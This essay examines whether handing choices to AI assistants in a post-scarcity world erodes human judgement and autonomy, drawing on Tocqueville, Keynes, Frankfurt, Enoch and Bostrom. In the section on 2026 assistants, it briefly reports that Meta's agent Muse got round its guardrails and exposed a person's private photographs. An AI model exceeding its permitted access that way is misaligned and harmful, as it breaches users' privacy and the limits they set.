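# Post-scarcity, delegation to AI systems and human self-determination

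## Abundance, delegation and the argument that agency is at risk

Post-scarcity is a condition in which nearly all material goods and services are available to everyone with almost no human labour. For a long time, the idea was discussed mainly by economists, socialists and science fiction writers, who asked whether it was possible and who would own the machines. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has raised new questions about delegation, because machines that could produce almost everything could probably also choose for people which treatment to take, which job to leave and eventually what goals to pursue. If the machines chose well, people would have good reason to let them. The questions are whether people who did so would lose the capacity to decide what is worth wanting, and whether that would be a loss for them even if their every want were met.

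### Post-scarcity and what would stay scarce

Post-scarcity and the end of paid work could each arrive without the other. If machines did every job and their owners kept the output, paid work would end and most people would be poor. A society could also have free food, housing and medicine while its members went on paying one another for live music or tennis lessons. The columnist Ezra Klein recounts a forecast that combines the two in his New York Times essay of October 2026, translated into Bulgarian as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*. Jacob Coxon, who had filed whistleblower complaints at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television host Jon Stewart to expect a society with no jobs, in which everyone draws a high income from the profits of fully automated production. That forecast depends heavily on the profits being shared, which automation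 does not guarantee.

In a post-instrumental world, almost nothing people want requires their own effort, because machines can achieve it better. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024). Such a world goes further than a post-scarce society, where a person might still have to train to get fit and study to understand algebra.

Some things would stay scarce however good machines became. Status would, because a person can rank high only if others rank lower. Attention would too, because people have limited waking hours, and someone who wants a particular person's friendship will not accept a machine's company as a substitute. Some locations are also unique, such as that of the house at the end of a headland. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy by rising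 above their neighbours. He thought the relative needs might have no limit.

Abundant production alone would not satisfy every want, because some wants conflict. Two people who both want to be the most admired poet in the country cannot both succeed. For a society to have no unmet wants, its members would also have to stop wanting what only one of them can have, or someone would have to make them stop.

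### Delegation, agency and self-determination

Delegation means letting another person or a system make a choice that one could have made oneself, as when a diner lets the waiter pick the wine. Buying a washing machine is not delegation, because the machine takes over a task while its owner makes the same choices as before. Taking advice is not delegation either, as long as the person weighs the advice before acting on it.

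Delegation varies most in how much a person hands over. A traveller may tell an assistant to book the 9.40 train to Leeds, to get her to Leeds cheaply, to plan a holiday she will like, or to decide what she should do with the next ten years. In the first case she has settled nearly everything herself, but by the last she has handed over the choice of aim.

Agency is the capacity to form aims and act on them effectively. Self-determination is governing oneself, whether as a person running their own life or a people running their common affairs. A person can have much of one and little of the other. A capable conscript has plenty of agency in his daily tasks while others decide the course of his life, and a free man without money decides his own course but can do little to pursue it.

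People have always delegated to one another, but the technology ethicist Brian Patrick Green argues in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (2025) that delegating to AI is different. When one person hands a job to another, someone still knows how to do it and can explain it, and with AI nobody can take that for granted. Most clients cannot follow their accountant's reasoning either, so the contrast is weaker for an individual than Green suggests. It is stronger for a whole society, which may have no one left who understands the work.

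Green also distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose a skill they once had, from dependency, in which people come to need a system that does something no human could ever do. Only deskilling can follow from delegation in the strict sense, because people can't delegate a choice they never had the power to make. But delegation can turn into dependency, because people who have lost the skill can no longer make the choice themselves and need the system to make it.

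### Earlier versions of the worry

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a mild despotism in which an elected and orderly government looks after its citizens' security, foresees their needs and manages their main concerns, until they seldom have occasion to use their own will. He compared it to a parent who wants the children never to grow up. He thought elections were a poor remedy, because people who have given up directing themselves in daily affairs will be bad at choosing who directs them. Contrary to the common view, he also held that freedom is more necessary in small things than in great ones. His chapter contains most of the modern argument, though he did not claim that the government would choose better than its citizens.

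In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), a machine takes the place of the government. People live underground in single rooms, where buttons bring food, music or a bath, and Vashti, the main character, shrinks from direct experience. As the Machine deteriorates, its users complain about the foul bathwater and the spoiled music for a while, then get used to both. Nobody understands the whole apparatus, and when it stops, they die. The ending is a warning about a machine that breaks, though readers usually take the story as a warning about dependence. Vashti shows what dependence on a working machine could do to a person. She is content and cannot see why her son should want to look at the stars from the surface of the earth.

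In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), Keynes forecast that, without major wars or a large rise in population, humanity could solve the problem of subsistence within a hundred years. A fifteen-hour working week might then satisfy most people's need for something to do. He expected that people bred to strive would then have trouble working out how to live well. His early example was the well-off wives of his own day, who had lost their traditional tasks and found nothing to replace them. Machines make no choices in the future Keynes describes. His grandchildren need the ability to decide what is worth wanting, as distinct from skill in getting it, and they need it more than their ancestors did, though they have had less practice.

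Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) describes a society that has removed the need for such judgement. Its World State breeds and trains each caste to enjoy its place, so that, as the Controller Mustapha Mond explains, people get what they want and never want what they cannot get. This also satisfies the desire for status, which material production could not do. Mond recalls an experiment resembling Keynes's future, in which the authorities cut the working day to four hours throughout Ireland. The result was unrest and greater consumption of soma, the State's drug. Of the four works, Huxley's comes closest to testing whether satisfied wants are enough, but the test is flawed because the World State deliberately stunts its lower castes before birth. Readers who recoil may be reacting to that rather than to contentment itself.

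### The argument in five premises

Put together, and with AI systems in the place of governments and controllers, the worry becomes an argument with five premises.

1. AI systems would make most choices better than people do, and at almost no cost.
2. People would therefore hand most of their choices over, including choices of aims.
3. They would then lose judgement about ends, or the systems would come to form their wants.
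4. That is a serious loss even if all wants are satisfied.
5. The loss is hard to notice and hard to reverse.

The conclusion is that abundance supplied by excellent machines puts human agency at risk, and that people have reason to act before they lose it.

Premise 1 is ambiguous. Green points out that a "better" decision may mean a faster one, one that needs no supervision, or one made with superior skill. The aims of the person who delegates provide a standard for judging choices of means, but no such standard is readily available for choices of aims. On the most charitable reading, the system would pick aims that the person would endorse if they were fully informed and had reflected at length, though it is doubtful that any system could do this reliably.

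The argument generously assumes an excellent chooser so that its conclusion does not depend on defects that engineers may one day repair. For the same reason, it is best to assume that the systems work as intended, have no hidden aims, serve the user before the manufacturer, and have not been hacked. Hostile or badly built machines are a serious but separate problem, because better products reduce that danger while increasing the one in the five premises by giving people more reason to rely on them.

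Premise 2 skips a step at the word "therefore". A better chooser gives people a reason to delegate only where they care more about the result than about choosing for themselves, and often they do not. For example, people cook at home in cities full of good restaurants. The premise's final clause, about aims, is a separate claim. Green describes people who continue to choose their goals but lose every means of reaching them unaided, and he calls them enslaved masters. If he is right, people hand over nearly everything except their aims, so premise 2 as stated would be false.

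Green does not believe that the aims would survive for long. He expects surveillance, recommendations, nudges and addiction to twist people's desires until the wants they express come from AI. This may well describe some commercial systems, but it relies on machines that serve somebody other than the user, and the assumption that systems work as intended rules those out. A defender of the argument therefore needs to show that losing the means leads to losing the ends even with machines that serve their users. One possible reason is that people find out what is worth wanting partly by pursuing it, learning what they must give up for it and changing course. Someone who receives every result without the pursuit would miss those lessons. This is plausible, but it is a psychological claim that needs evidence.

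The two halves of premise 3, the loss of judgement about ends and the shaping of wants by AI systems, are independent. A person may lose that judgement while her wants still come from habit or from other people, and a system may shape the wants of someone whose judgement is still sound. Which half a critic attacks also affects premise 4. If a system has formed the wants it satisfies, their satisfaction proves little, because a sufficiently capable system could make people want whatever it could already supply. If people's wants are still their own and only their judgement has faded, satisfaction counts for more, and premise 4 is harder to defend. In either form, premise 4 is a claim about value, so experiments alone could not settle it.

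Premise 5 makes the outcome hard to escape as well as regrettable. If the loss were easy to see and undo, people could try delegating for a decade and take their choices back if they disliked it. But a person can check whether her judgement has declined only by using that same judgement, and if a whole society has lost the skill, there may be nobody to relearn it from. Neither point shows that the loss is permanent. People do relearn languages they have half forgotten, and whether they can recover the skill of choosing presumably depends on how much of it they had to begin with, so an adult who delegates after forty years of choosing is in a different position from a child who has never chosen.

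### Personal assistants and expert opinion in 2026

People can begin to delegate long before goods are free, so none of this requires full post-scarcity. On 8 September 2026 Meta launched a personal AI agent called Muse for adults in the United States. An AI agent acts on the user's behalf as well as answering questions. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026), users can connect Muse to their email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and smart-home apps and can withdraw access at any time. It keeps working when they are away.

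The user gives Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, a goal, and it draws up a plan, fills in forms and negotiates. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that the goals may be as large as a yearlong exercise plan or a new business. She also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promising everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" and works day and night on its owner's relationships, health, career and finances.

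The user still nominally sets the aims, as in Green's picture, but the line between approving and delegating has already moved. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails* describes a system that seeks approval before it sends an email or completes a purchase but carries out "low-risk" tasks without it. Somebody has to decide which tasks are low-risk, and users who never see those tasks can't easily object. Tocqueville thought freedom was most necessary in small things like these. Meta's vice president of AI products, Vishal Shah, told Engadget that users just have to get more and more comfortable with giving Muse access to more. His remark expresses a vendor's hope and isn't evidence of what people will do, but it amounts to a plan to bring about what premise 2 describes.

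The assumption that systems work as intended does not yet hold for Muse. Khaleej Times reports that Meta staff described mixed results in internal posts. One employee found Muse so useful on a honeymoon that they called it "the third participant", while another described an agent that got round its guardrails and exposed a person's private photographs. Rival products are still appearing quickly. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* names assistants from Google and OpenAI alongside Muse and reports researchers' fear that users will become thoughtless "approvers". It describes this as part of gradual disempowerment, a wider process in which AI displaces human labour and decision-making across society.

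Klein starts from the same assumption as the five premises, setting catastrophe aside and supposing that AI develops as its inventors and investors hope. He asks readers to imagine a red button that would make China a superpower so far ahead that Americans could barely follow what happens at the frontier of science and industry. If Americans press it, they get new medicines, cheap energy and a life of ease, but they can never regain the control they give up. He then puts AI in China's place. Klein doubts that people would run out of things to do, and finds it much easier to imagine control and understanding of public life passing gradually to machines. The thought experiment is a good way to test whether someone values control for its own sake. It is less useful for showing how the loss would happen, because pressing the button is a single, conspicuous decision, and people who delegate gradually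 never have to make such a decision.

Experts take the risk seriously but do not rank it first. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* describes them as split over how much control people will keep over essential decisions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which panel members answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see each other's ratings and reasons between rounds. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries assessed 24 risks from AI over the following five years. One was "loss of human agency and autonomy". Its definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems, or systems making decisions that diminish human control, so that people may lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become "cognitively enfeebled". Specialists rated the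 severity of only those risks in which they claimed expertise, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

Loss of agency was not among the five most severe risks, which included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power. It was also outside the top five when each panellist named up to three chief concerns. The panel still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. In that scenario, loss of agency was between 5 and 10 per cent, and only five risks were above 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues present these figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

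A larger difficulty is that the panel's severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, none of which was the loss of judgement in people who are safe, rich and satisfied. Harm counted as catastrophic if it meant, for example, more than a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or a civilisation-scale collapse of rights, democracy or privacy. The experts' written comments on loss of agency reflect this scale. One cited financial losses above 10,000 dollars, and another cited suicides among people who rely on AI for emotional support. A middling score is therefore weak evidence about premise 4, which concerns a loss that remains even without any of these harms.

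The comments bear more directly on premise 5. One panellist, writing about the related risk of overreliance, warned that judgement erodes silently, in a self-reinforcing process that is extremely difficult to reverse once it is built into institutions. Another expected loss of agency to be badly neglected over the next five years, even though that might be the only period in which action could prevent the worst cases, and predicted that people would come to depend too heavily on interacting AI agents to switch them off. The panellists disagreed about who should prevent this. One held users primarily responsible and wanted them to think critically when delegating, while another held developers primarily responsible because their design choices determine how much autonomy users keep.

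## What autonomy consists of

In their survey, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate "loss of human agency and autonomy" as a single risk. But people use "agency" for at least five things, and an AI assistant could take one away while adding to another.

People mean different things by agency. Some mean having options, as a diner with a long menu does. Some mean power over the outcome, which a voter in a national election almost entirely lacks despite having options. Some mean skill, which a surgeon stranded far from any hospital keeps even though she can do little with it. Others mean making the decision oneself, as a patient does when he picks his own treatment, however little he knows about medicine. Others mean living by one's own values, which a nun may do while her superior decides where she lives and what work she does.

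A traveller with a good AI assistant gains options and power over outcomes, because it finds trains she would have overlooked and wins refunds she would have given up on. She also makes fewer decisions herself, and may become less skilled at planning journeys. Whether her life fits her values better than before depends on what the assistant books.

Autonomy means governing one's own life. It has more to do with whether the desires that move a person are really hers than with her options or her power over outcomes, which philosophers usually treat as matters of freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), most theories require both competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the desires are in some sense the person's own. A person can be autonomous in general but not in a particular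 matter, as with a smoker who cannot quit. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four meanings of the word: the capacity to govern oneself, actually doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights.

The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have and which protects them from other people running their lives, from ideal autonomy, which few people, if any, attain. An adult who lets an assistant plan her week keeps her basic autonomy. The loss described as serious in premise 4 would at first be a loss of ideal autonomy, so people could easily miss it and sceptics dismiss it.

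### Desires, their history and the reasons behind them

In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both want the drug, only one of whom is happy to be moved by that desire. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, describes this as the central example in a body of work that led many philosophers to think of autonomy as authenticity. Frankfurt held that people have desires about their desires, including second-order volitions, which are wishes that a particular desire would move them to act. On this account, a person is autonomous when he acts on a desire that he wholeheartedly wants to be moved by, so only the willing addict is autonomous in taking the drug.

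Critics ask what it means to identify with a desire. If it only means admitting that the desire is there, the unwilling addict can do that too. If it means approving of the desire, then people are not autonomous when they act on traits they dislike in themselves, even traits that are plainly their own. Critics also object that the second-order wish must itself be shown to be the person's own. Someone who has manipulated a person's desires may have manipulated her opinion of them as well, and appealing to a third-order wish only raises the same problem again.

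John Christman responded in 1991 by adding a historical condition, which Mele (2020) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be explained by anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational. Someone whose assistant has gradually turned her into a keen golfer therefore has to ask whether she would have resisted had she watched it happen. The test is sensible, but it requires a guess about what she would have done, and it doesn't settle which influences inhibit reflection. Mikhail Valdman, whose view *Autonomy and History* (2014) discusses, thinks that a desire's origins are irrelevant if the person has decided after deliberation that it is worth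 keeping and acting on.

Rival accounts hold that autonomy consists of the ability to respond to real reasons. In Knutzen's version, autonomous people can recognise what genuinely matters and act on it, and authenticity is secondary. A man may endorse his desires and approve of their history, yet be unable to see that his daughter's illness is a reason to come home. On Knutzen's view, that inability is a defect in the man's autonomy. Of the accounts discussed here, this one comes closest to describing judgement about ends.

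An account of autonomy that requires the ability to see reasons may give officials an excuse to overrule anyone whose values they think mistaken. Knutzen argues that the view, properly understood, need not conflict with liberal commitments. Requiring only the ability reduces the risk, because people can be able to see a reason and still ignore it. In practice, though, it may be very hard to tell someone who cannot see a reason from someone who sees it and disagrees.

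### Sovereignty, non-alienation and the link between them

Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2024), distinguishes two values that the word "autonomy" covers. "Sovereignty" is having the decision be one's own to make, and "non-alienation" is living in line with one's deep commitments. He imagines that he is committed to a diet, for the sake of his health and the people he loves, but gives in to a dessert. He has sovereignty, since the decision was his, but lacks non-alienation because it went against his deep commitments. If his son instead takes the dessert away while he protests, his life fits his commitments better, but he loses sovereignty because he no longer has the final word.

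He uses the distinction to explain what is wrong with nudges. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option or making it noticeably harder or more expensive to choose. For example, an employer may enrol its workers in a pension scheme unless they tick a box to leave. Many people feel that even a helpful nudge reduces a person's autonomy, but the usual complaints do not apply, because the employer threatens nobody, removes no option and may be completely open about its plan.

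Enoch illustrates the puzzle with a cafeteria. A diner keeps kosher, cares about it, and has a weakness for bacon. The owner knows that customers tend to take what is at eye level, so he puts the bacon somewhere else. The diner could still take it just as easily, so his sovereignty is intact. He eats a kosher lunch, so there is no alienation either. Yet something seems to be missing compared with a lunch where he sees the bacon and resists it.

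Enoch identifies what is missing by borrowing an idea from the theory of knowledge. An archer may shoot skilfully and still hit the bullseye by luck, not because of her skill. Some philosophers think that knowledge has the same structure, so a well-formed belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge. Enoch argues that full autonomy has this structure too. The decision must be the person's own, and she must live by her commitments because it was her own.

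When the diner resists the bacon unaided, his own choice and his commitment to keeping kosher explain well why he left it. When the owner has nudged him, they leave much of his behavior unexplained. He still makes his own choice and still keeps kosher, but the nudge breaks the link between the two.

The "because" in this argument cannot be purely causal, since every choice has countless causes, including the meeting of the diner's parents. Enoch uses "because" to pick out whatever a good explanation of the choice would have to mention. A deliberate plan to steer the diner usually belongs in that explanation, while an accidental arrangement of the dishes usually does not. The loss of autonomy comes in degrees. If almost everybody stays with a default pension, the default explains nearly all of the saving and the workers' own decisions explain very little. Telling the diner that a dish contains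 bacon does not harm his autonomy, because he uses the information in his own reasoning.

Enoch concludes that effective nudges practically always reduce autonomy somewhat. This holds when a sign at the door announces the nudge, and when people nudge themselves, for example by keeping chocolate out of their own office. In his view, whether a nudge is wrong depends on what the people involved owe one another, and even a nudge that wrongs someone may do enough good to be justified.

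One weakness of the account is that it could make the loss of autonomy seem smaller as delegation spreads. A good explanation leaves out what everyone takes for granted, which is why fire investigators seldom mention oxygen. Once everybody has an AI assistant, people may stop mentioning it when they explain how someone came to live as she does, and "she chose it" may again be accepted as a full explanation. Enoch concedes in a footnote that things may be different where everyone assumes that nudging is common. He also suggests that only contexts relevant to the person's own autonomy should count, but he is not sure how to identify them.

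### The perfect assistant, the servant and the bad chooser

Suppose Ines has an assistant that always picks what she would have picked. It chose her flat, her dentist and her evening class. She can overrule it whenever she likes but never has a reason to. Suppose also that her own choices would have matched her values, since an assistant that copied a weak-willed person would copy the lapses too.

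Walter is a servant whose master decides where Walter lives, what work he does and when he may travel. The master is always considerate, and Walter wants no other life.

A person can choose freely and still choose badly. Suppose Colin has spent fifteen years and most of his savings on a lawsuit over his neighbour's hedge. He understands his situation, nobody is pushing him, and he is wholeheartedly committed to the lawsuit.

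| Account | Ines and the perfect assistant | Walter, the contented servant | Colin, who chooses freely and badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: acting on desires one wants to be moved by | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Christman: the person would also accept how the desires arose | Autonomous, unless the assistant has shaped her wants in ways she would have resisted | Depends on how he came to be content | Autonomous, if he would accept how the grudge developed |
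| Knutzen: being able to respond to real reasons | Autonomous while she keeps the ability | Depends on whether he could recognise a reason to leave | Autonomous if he could recognise a reason to stop |
| Enoch: sovereignty | Kept, if being able to overrule the assistant is enough | Lost | Kept |
| Enoch: non-alienation | Kept | Kept, if service is truly one of his deep commitments | Kept |
| Enoch: the link between the two | Weakened or broken | Missing, because he has no sovereignty | Intact |

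Walter is the most awkward case for Frankfurt. Knutzen discusses a similar one from the philosopher Thomas Hill, a wife who gladly serves her husband and tends not to form interests or ideals of her own. Some philosophers count her as autonomous because she freely chose to defer. Others think that autonomy requires a more independent mind, or that nobody is autonomous while another person has that much power over them. This last view implies that Walter is not autonomous, as most people would expect, but it implies the same about people who freely and thoughtfully join a strict religious order. It therefore builds a particular idea of the good life into the definition of autonomy. Walter's wants may also have shrunk to fit his circumstances, a problem that Enoch takes up in separate work on adaptive preferences.

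Colin's case is easier if we distinguish choosing badly from failing to govern oneself. Enoch thinks that, within limits, people can make bad choices autonomously, and that their sovereignty and non-alienation still have value when they do. He also suggests there may be a larger achievement, in which a person reaches something good, in line with her commitments, because the decision was hers. Colin falls short of this larger achievement. If he woke every morning wishing he could drop the lawsuit, he would also fail Frankfurt's test and lose non-alienation, like Enoch with the dessert.

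Ines is sovereign if sovereignty means having the last word, but if it means making up her own mind, she gave most of it up when she switched the assistant on. In Feinberg's terms, she keeps the capacity to govern herself but seldom uses it. Enoch's diner still picks his own lunch, so if moving the bacon weakens the link between sovereignty and non-alienation, the assistant should weaken it further. Any explanation of why Ines lives by the river would be poor if it left out the assistant.

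On the other hand, the assistant works from Ines's values, and she decided to have it. Enoch makes a similar allowance for a cafeteria that announces its nudges, where the diner's decision to walk in partly explains what he eats. Ines's decision presumably matters less with time, because switching on an assistant at twenty-five explains rather little about the life it has arranged for her by sixty.

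### What follows for premise 4

If the assistant does not change what Ines wants, she loses nothing on Frankfurt's or Christman's account, and she keeps non-alienation. On Knutzen's account, she loses nothing until her ability to recognise reasons declines, and whether it would is a question for psychologists. She loses something immediately only if it matters that she makes her own decisions, or that her life fits her values because of decisions she made. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about Ines and still disagree about premise 4, because one cares how well her life fits her values and the other cares whether that fit is her own doing. Valdman, as Enoch reads him, denies that anything like sovereignty has value.

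The verdicts change if the assistant formed the wants it satisfies. Ines may then have lost autonomy by Christman's test, but not by Frankfurt's if she approves of her new wants.

A critic could accept everything Enoch describes and deny that the broken link matters in itself. Ines has a life that fits her values and can change it whenever she likes, so it is hard to say how she is worse off. People may value making their own choices only because it usually gets them a life that suits them, and the assistant guarantees that. The critic can add that if the link did matter in itself, the cafeteria owner should put the bacon in front of the kosher diner so that the diner would deserve full credit for resisting it, which seems absurd.

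Enoch has several replies to the point about the bacon. There may be some reason to make the choice harder, but other reasons can outweigh it, and people do sometimes set one another challenges. He also thinks that people should generally not aim at autonomy. He draws on the social theorist Jon Elster's idea of states that are essentially by-products, such as spontaneity and sleep. People tend to miss these states when they try for them directly and to reach them when they are busy with something else. Autonomy can therefore be valuable without giving cafeteria owners a reason to tempt their customers.

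That reply explains how the link could have weight without absurd results, but it does not show that the link has any. Enoch's comparison with knowledge gives some support, since people admire a hit that comes from skill more than a lucky one. *Why Isn't (Purely) Epistemic Autonomy of Value?*, a draft Enoch circulated in 2023, gives a better example. Suppose that his mother would choose a romantic partner for him more wisely than he would. He could still sensibly refuse her help and accept a worse choice in order to make it himself, which he would have no reason to do if choosing for himself had no value. That value is limited, however, because it might be rational to let her choose if she could guarantee him eternal bliss.

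The example is convincing for partners, though perhaps partly for a reason specific to them. People generally want their partner to have chosen them, and a matchmaker cannot provide that. But in the same draft, Enoch sees no threat to his autonomy in letting somebody else choose his pension plan, because all he wants is the right plan. This is consistent with his complaint about default pensions, because a worker whose employer picks the default never decided to hand over the choice.

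The link therefore probably matters somewhat in itself, mainly for choices that a person would mind someone else making, even if the other person chose well. These probably include choices about what to live for. That lends support to premise 4, which concerns judgement about ends, but little to worries about assistants that book trains or compare insurance.

The by-product reply also makes it harder to use the value of autonomy as a reason for refusing help. If people who pursue autonomy often fail to achieve it, then wanting more autonomy is often a poor reason for Ines to ignore her assistant on a particular evening. Her autonomy may give the people who design assistants a better reason to act, because Enoch allows that one person's autonomy can give other people reasons to act.

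The word "serious" in premise 4 still needs justifying, because the loss in any one delegated choice is usually small. Enoch tentatively suggests that autonomy might give people no direct reason to act in single choices but still give them one when they consider their lives as a whole. He compares this with the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who accepts money for each barely noticeable increase in pain and ends up in agony that he would pay to escape. Similarly, Ines may be right each time that choosing a dentist or an evening class is not worth the trouble, and still regret a life in which she has decided almost nothing. Enoch's paper on nudging describes a partner who waits until after a good dinner to bring up the holiday, knowing that the other will be more likely to agree. This matters little if it happens once, but few people would want a marriage in which almost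 every decision came about that way.

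## Whether abundance leaves people more to decide or less

Even if Ines had no assistant, abundance would change which lives she could afford and how much dep

ends on the one she picks. Optimists point to the wider range of lives, while pessimists worry that a choice becomes pointless when every option turns out well.

### Real freedom and capability

Material need determines many of people's choices for them. A woman who would like to study mosses takes a job in a warehouse because her rent is due on Friday. Nobody forces her, and she chose the warehouse over a call centre, but she never had a real say in how to spend her days.

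The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs built a theory of justice around such cases in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). Gough explains in *Justifying Basic Income* (1996) that, on this theory, a free society enforces people's rights, lets each person own herself, and gives each person the greatest possible opportunity to do whatever she might want. The last condition turns formal freedom into real freedom. It requires that the person with the fewest opportunities have at least as many as the worst-off person would have under any other feasible arrangement. Van Parijs is concerned with both the goods people can buy and the lives they can choose between, including lives with more leisure and less work. He concludes that the state should pay everyone the highest income it can sustain, whether or not they are poor or willing to work.

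Van Parijs and Vanderborght insist that their case for a basic income does not depend on robots taking over, but robots would strengthen it. One limit on the income is that people may earn less if the state taxes their earnings too heavily, leaving less to share out. If machines produced nearly everything, it would hardly matter whether people kept working. The environment would still limit the income, but it could probably rise until nobody had to work for money.

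Van Parijs defines real freedom as the ability to do whatever one might want to do, which includes options a person does not currently want. Without the word "might", someone could make a person freer by manipulating her until she wanted only what she already had. Under this definition, Walter, the contented servant, lacks real freedom if he could not leave his master, even if he has no wish to. A society in which machines satisfy every want may likewise be unfree, if its members have few options and have learned to want no others.

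Karl Widerquist, in *Why We Demand an Unconditional Basic Income*, doubts that real freedom can explain why a basic income should be unconditional and cover basic needs. He prefers a narrower idea, "effective control self-ownership", which is roughly the power to refuse to work for other people. The woman in the warehouse would gain under either idea, because she could turn down the job and study her mosses.

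Van Parijs acknowledges that real freedom is close to the economist Amartya Sen's idea of capability. For Sen, a functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, and a capability is a functioning she could achieve if she chose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of two people in the same nutritional state, one fasting and the other starving. Only the fasting person could choose to eat. Material abundance would give the starving person that option too.

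More resources do not always give people more capability. Robeyns and Byskov explain in *The capability approach* that a person's ability to turn resources into a functioning depends on personal, social and environmental "conversion factors". A free library, for example, is of little use to an adult who never learned to read. Judgement about ends is plausibly a conversion factor too, because people who cannot tell which lives are worth living gain little from having more lives to choose from. If premise 3 is correct and people would lose this judgement, abundance could keep adding to their options while they became less able to use them.

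Need still dictates how most people live, and for them the optimistic case is strong. But real freedom and capability measure what a person could do or be, not how much it matters which option she chooses.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is about a world in which that question becomes pressing. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do virtually all paid work. In deep redundancy, machines are also better at almost everything people do for themselves, so the world is post-instrumental.

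Bostrom considers shallow redundancy the easier problem. His answer is a leisure culture, in which people learn to enjoy conversation, sport, nature, the arts and spiritual life. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, reports that this would mean rebuilding the school curriculum around enjoyment and appreciation instead of usefulness. The *Book review* of *Deep Utopia* on the blog Bayesian Investor highlights two precedents Bostrom gives for life without paid work, retirement and the end of child labour, which few people regard as disasters. These are helpful but limited, because children are preparing for adult life and most retired people have decades of work behind them.

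Deep redundancy also affects leisure. Tiny robots could condition someone's body while she sleeps, so she wouldn't need to run to stay fit, and a machine could edit Portuguese into her brain, so she wouldn't need to study it. Even raising children might become unnecessary. Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligent AI could be a perfect substitute for a parent, so that by raising your child yourself "you would in fact be slightly harming your child".

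Ginevra Davis points out in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* that many activities people think they value for their own sake have a large practical component and lose their appeal without it. A father enjoys reading to his daughter at bedtime partly because it is good for her. If a machine reads better and she learns more from it, he may still enjoy reading to her, but he has a reason to stop.

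In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical necessities, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton. He thinks they give shape to people's lives much as the shell holds the insect's soft parts together, and he asks what would happen to people if these necessities disappeared.

Bostrom's worry is mainly about purpose, but it applies to decisions too. Suppose the runner is choosing between a run and the sofa. Today she will be less fit if she often picks the sofa, so she has something to weigh. Once the robots keep her fit either way, she only has to ask herself what she feels like doing. She still has the choice, and may have a hundred more like it, but she can hardly make a bad one.

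Material abundance alone would not go this far, because people would still have limited time. Someone who spends thirty years playing the cello cannot spend the same years studying mosses, even if cellos, microscopes and teachers are all free. The choice would still be serious, and it would be more fully their own because they would not need money. This would change only if technology could also supply skills instantly or extend life enormously, and a post-scarcity society could exist long before either became possible.

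Even in Bostrom's more extreme world, decisions about which desires to keep would become weightier. In the summary of *Deep Utopia* on his website, Bostrom (2024) supposes that human nature becomes fully malleable, so that people could change their moods, abilities and desires. Someone who removed her love of music would change what counts as a good evening for her from then on, and might not want that love back. A mistake about which desires to keep could therefore be serious even where mistakes about how to satisfy them hardly matter.

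*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests, more pessimistically, that abundance could make people worse off because human brains evolved under scarcity. It argues that true freedom requires people to set limits on their desires consciously rather than leave technology to determine them. The evolutionary claim is speculative, but the point about limits is sensible. Setting such limits is a decision about ends, which most people don't have to make now because lack of money already limits them.

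Abundance would give people more decisions about what to live for while making their practical decisions matter less. This is a good change for people who already have sound judgement, but if people learn what is worth wanting partly by pursuing things, it is riskier for those who have yet to develop that judgement.

### Bostrom's replies and Hammerton's criticism

Bostrom is ultimately optimistic. In the Clearer Thinking interview he begins with pleasure, which he suspects may be the most important good and which technology could supply in extraordinary amounts. He then adds what he calls experience texture, meaning that people could take their pleasure in beauty, truth or goodness, with minds better able to appreciate them. Such a life would be rich in experience but involve no activity.

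He suggests that artificial purposes could supply the activity. A golfer sets herself the goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes using only a club, so picking up the ball and dropping it in would not achieve her goal. People in a post-instrumental world could likewise adopt goals that exclude help from machines. Mountaineers already do this when they climb Everest, although a helicopter could in principle take them to the top.

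The Astral Codex Ten review of *Deep Utopia* questions whether sport would survive. If scientists could predict exactly how much each person would lift after each year of perfect training, weightlifting would become a contest in never missing a session. If people could redesign their bodies, competitors might mostly argue over which designs were legal. The objection is good against contests of raw ability but has less force against chess, where players kept competing and drawing large audiences after computers became far better than any of them.

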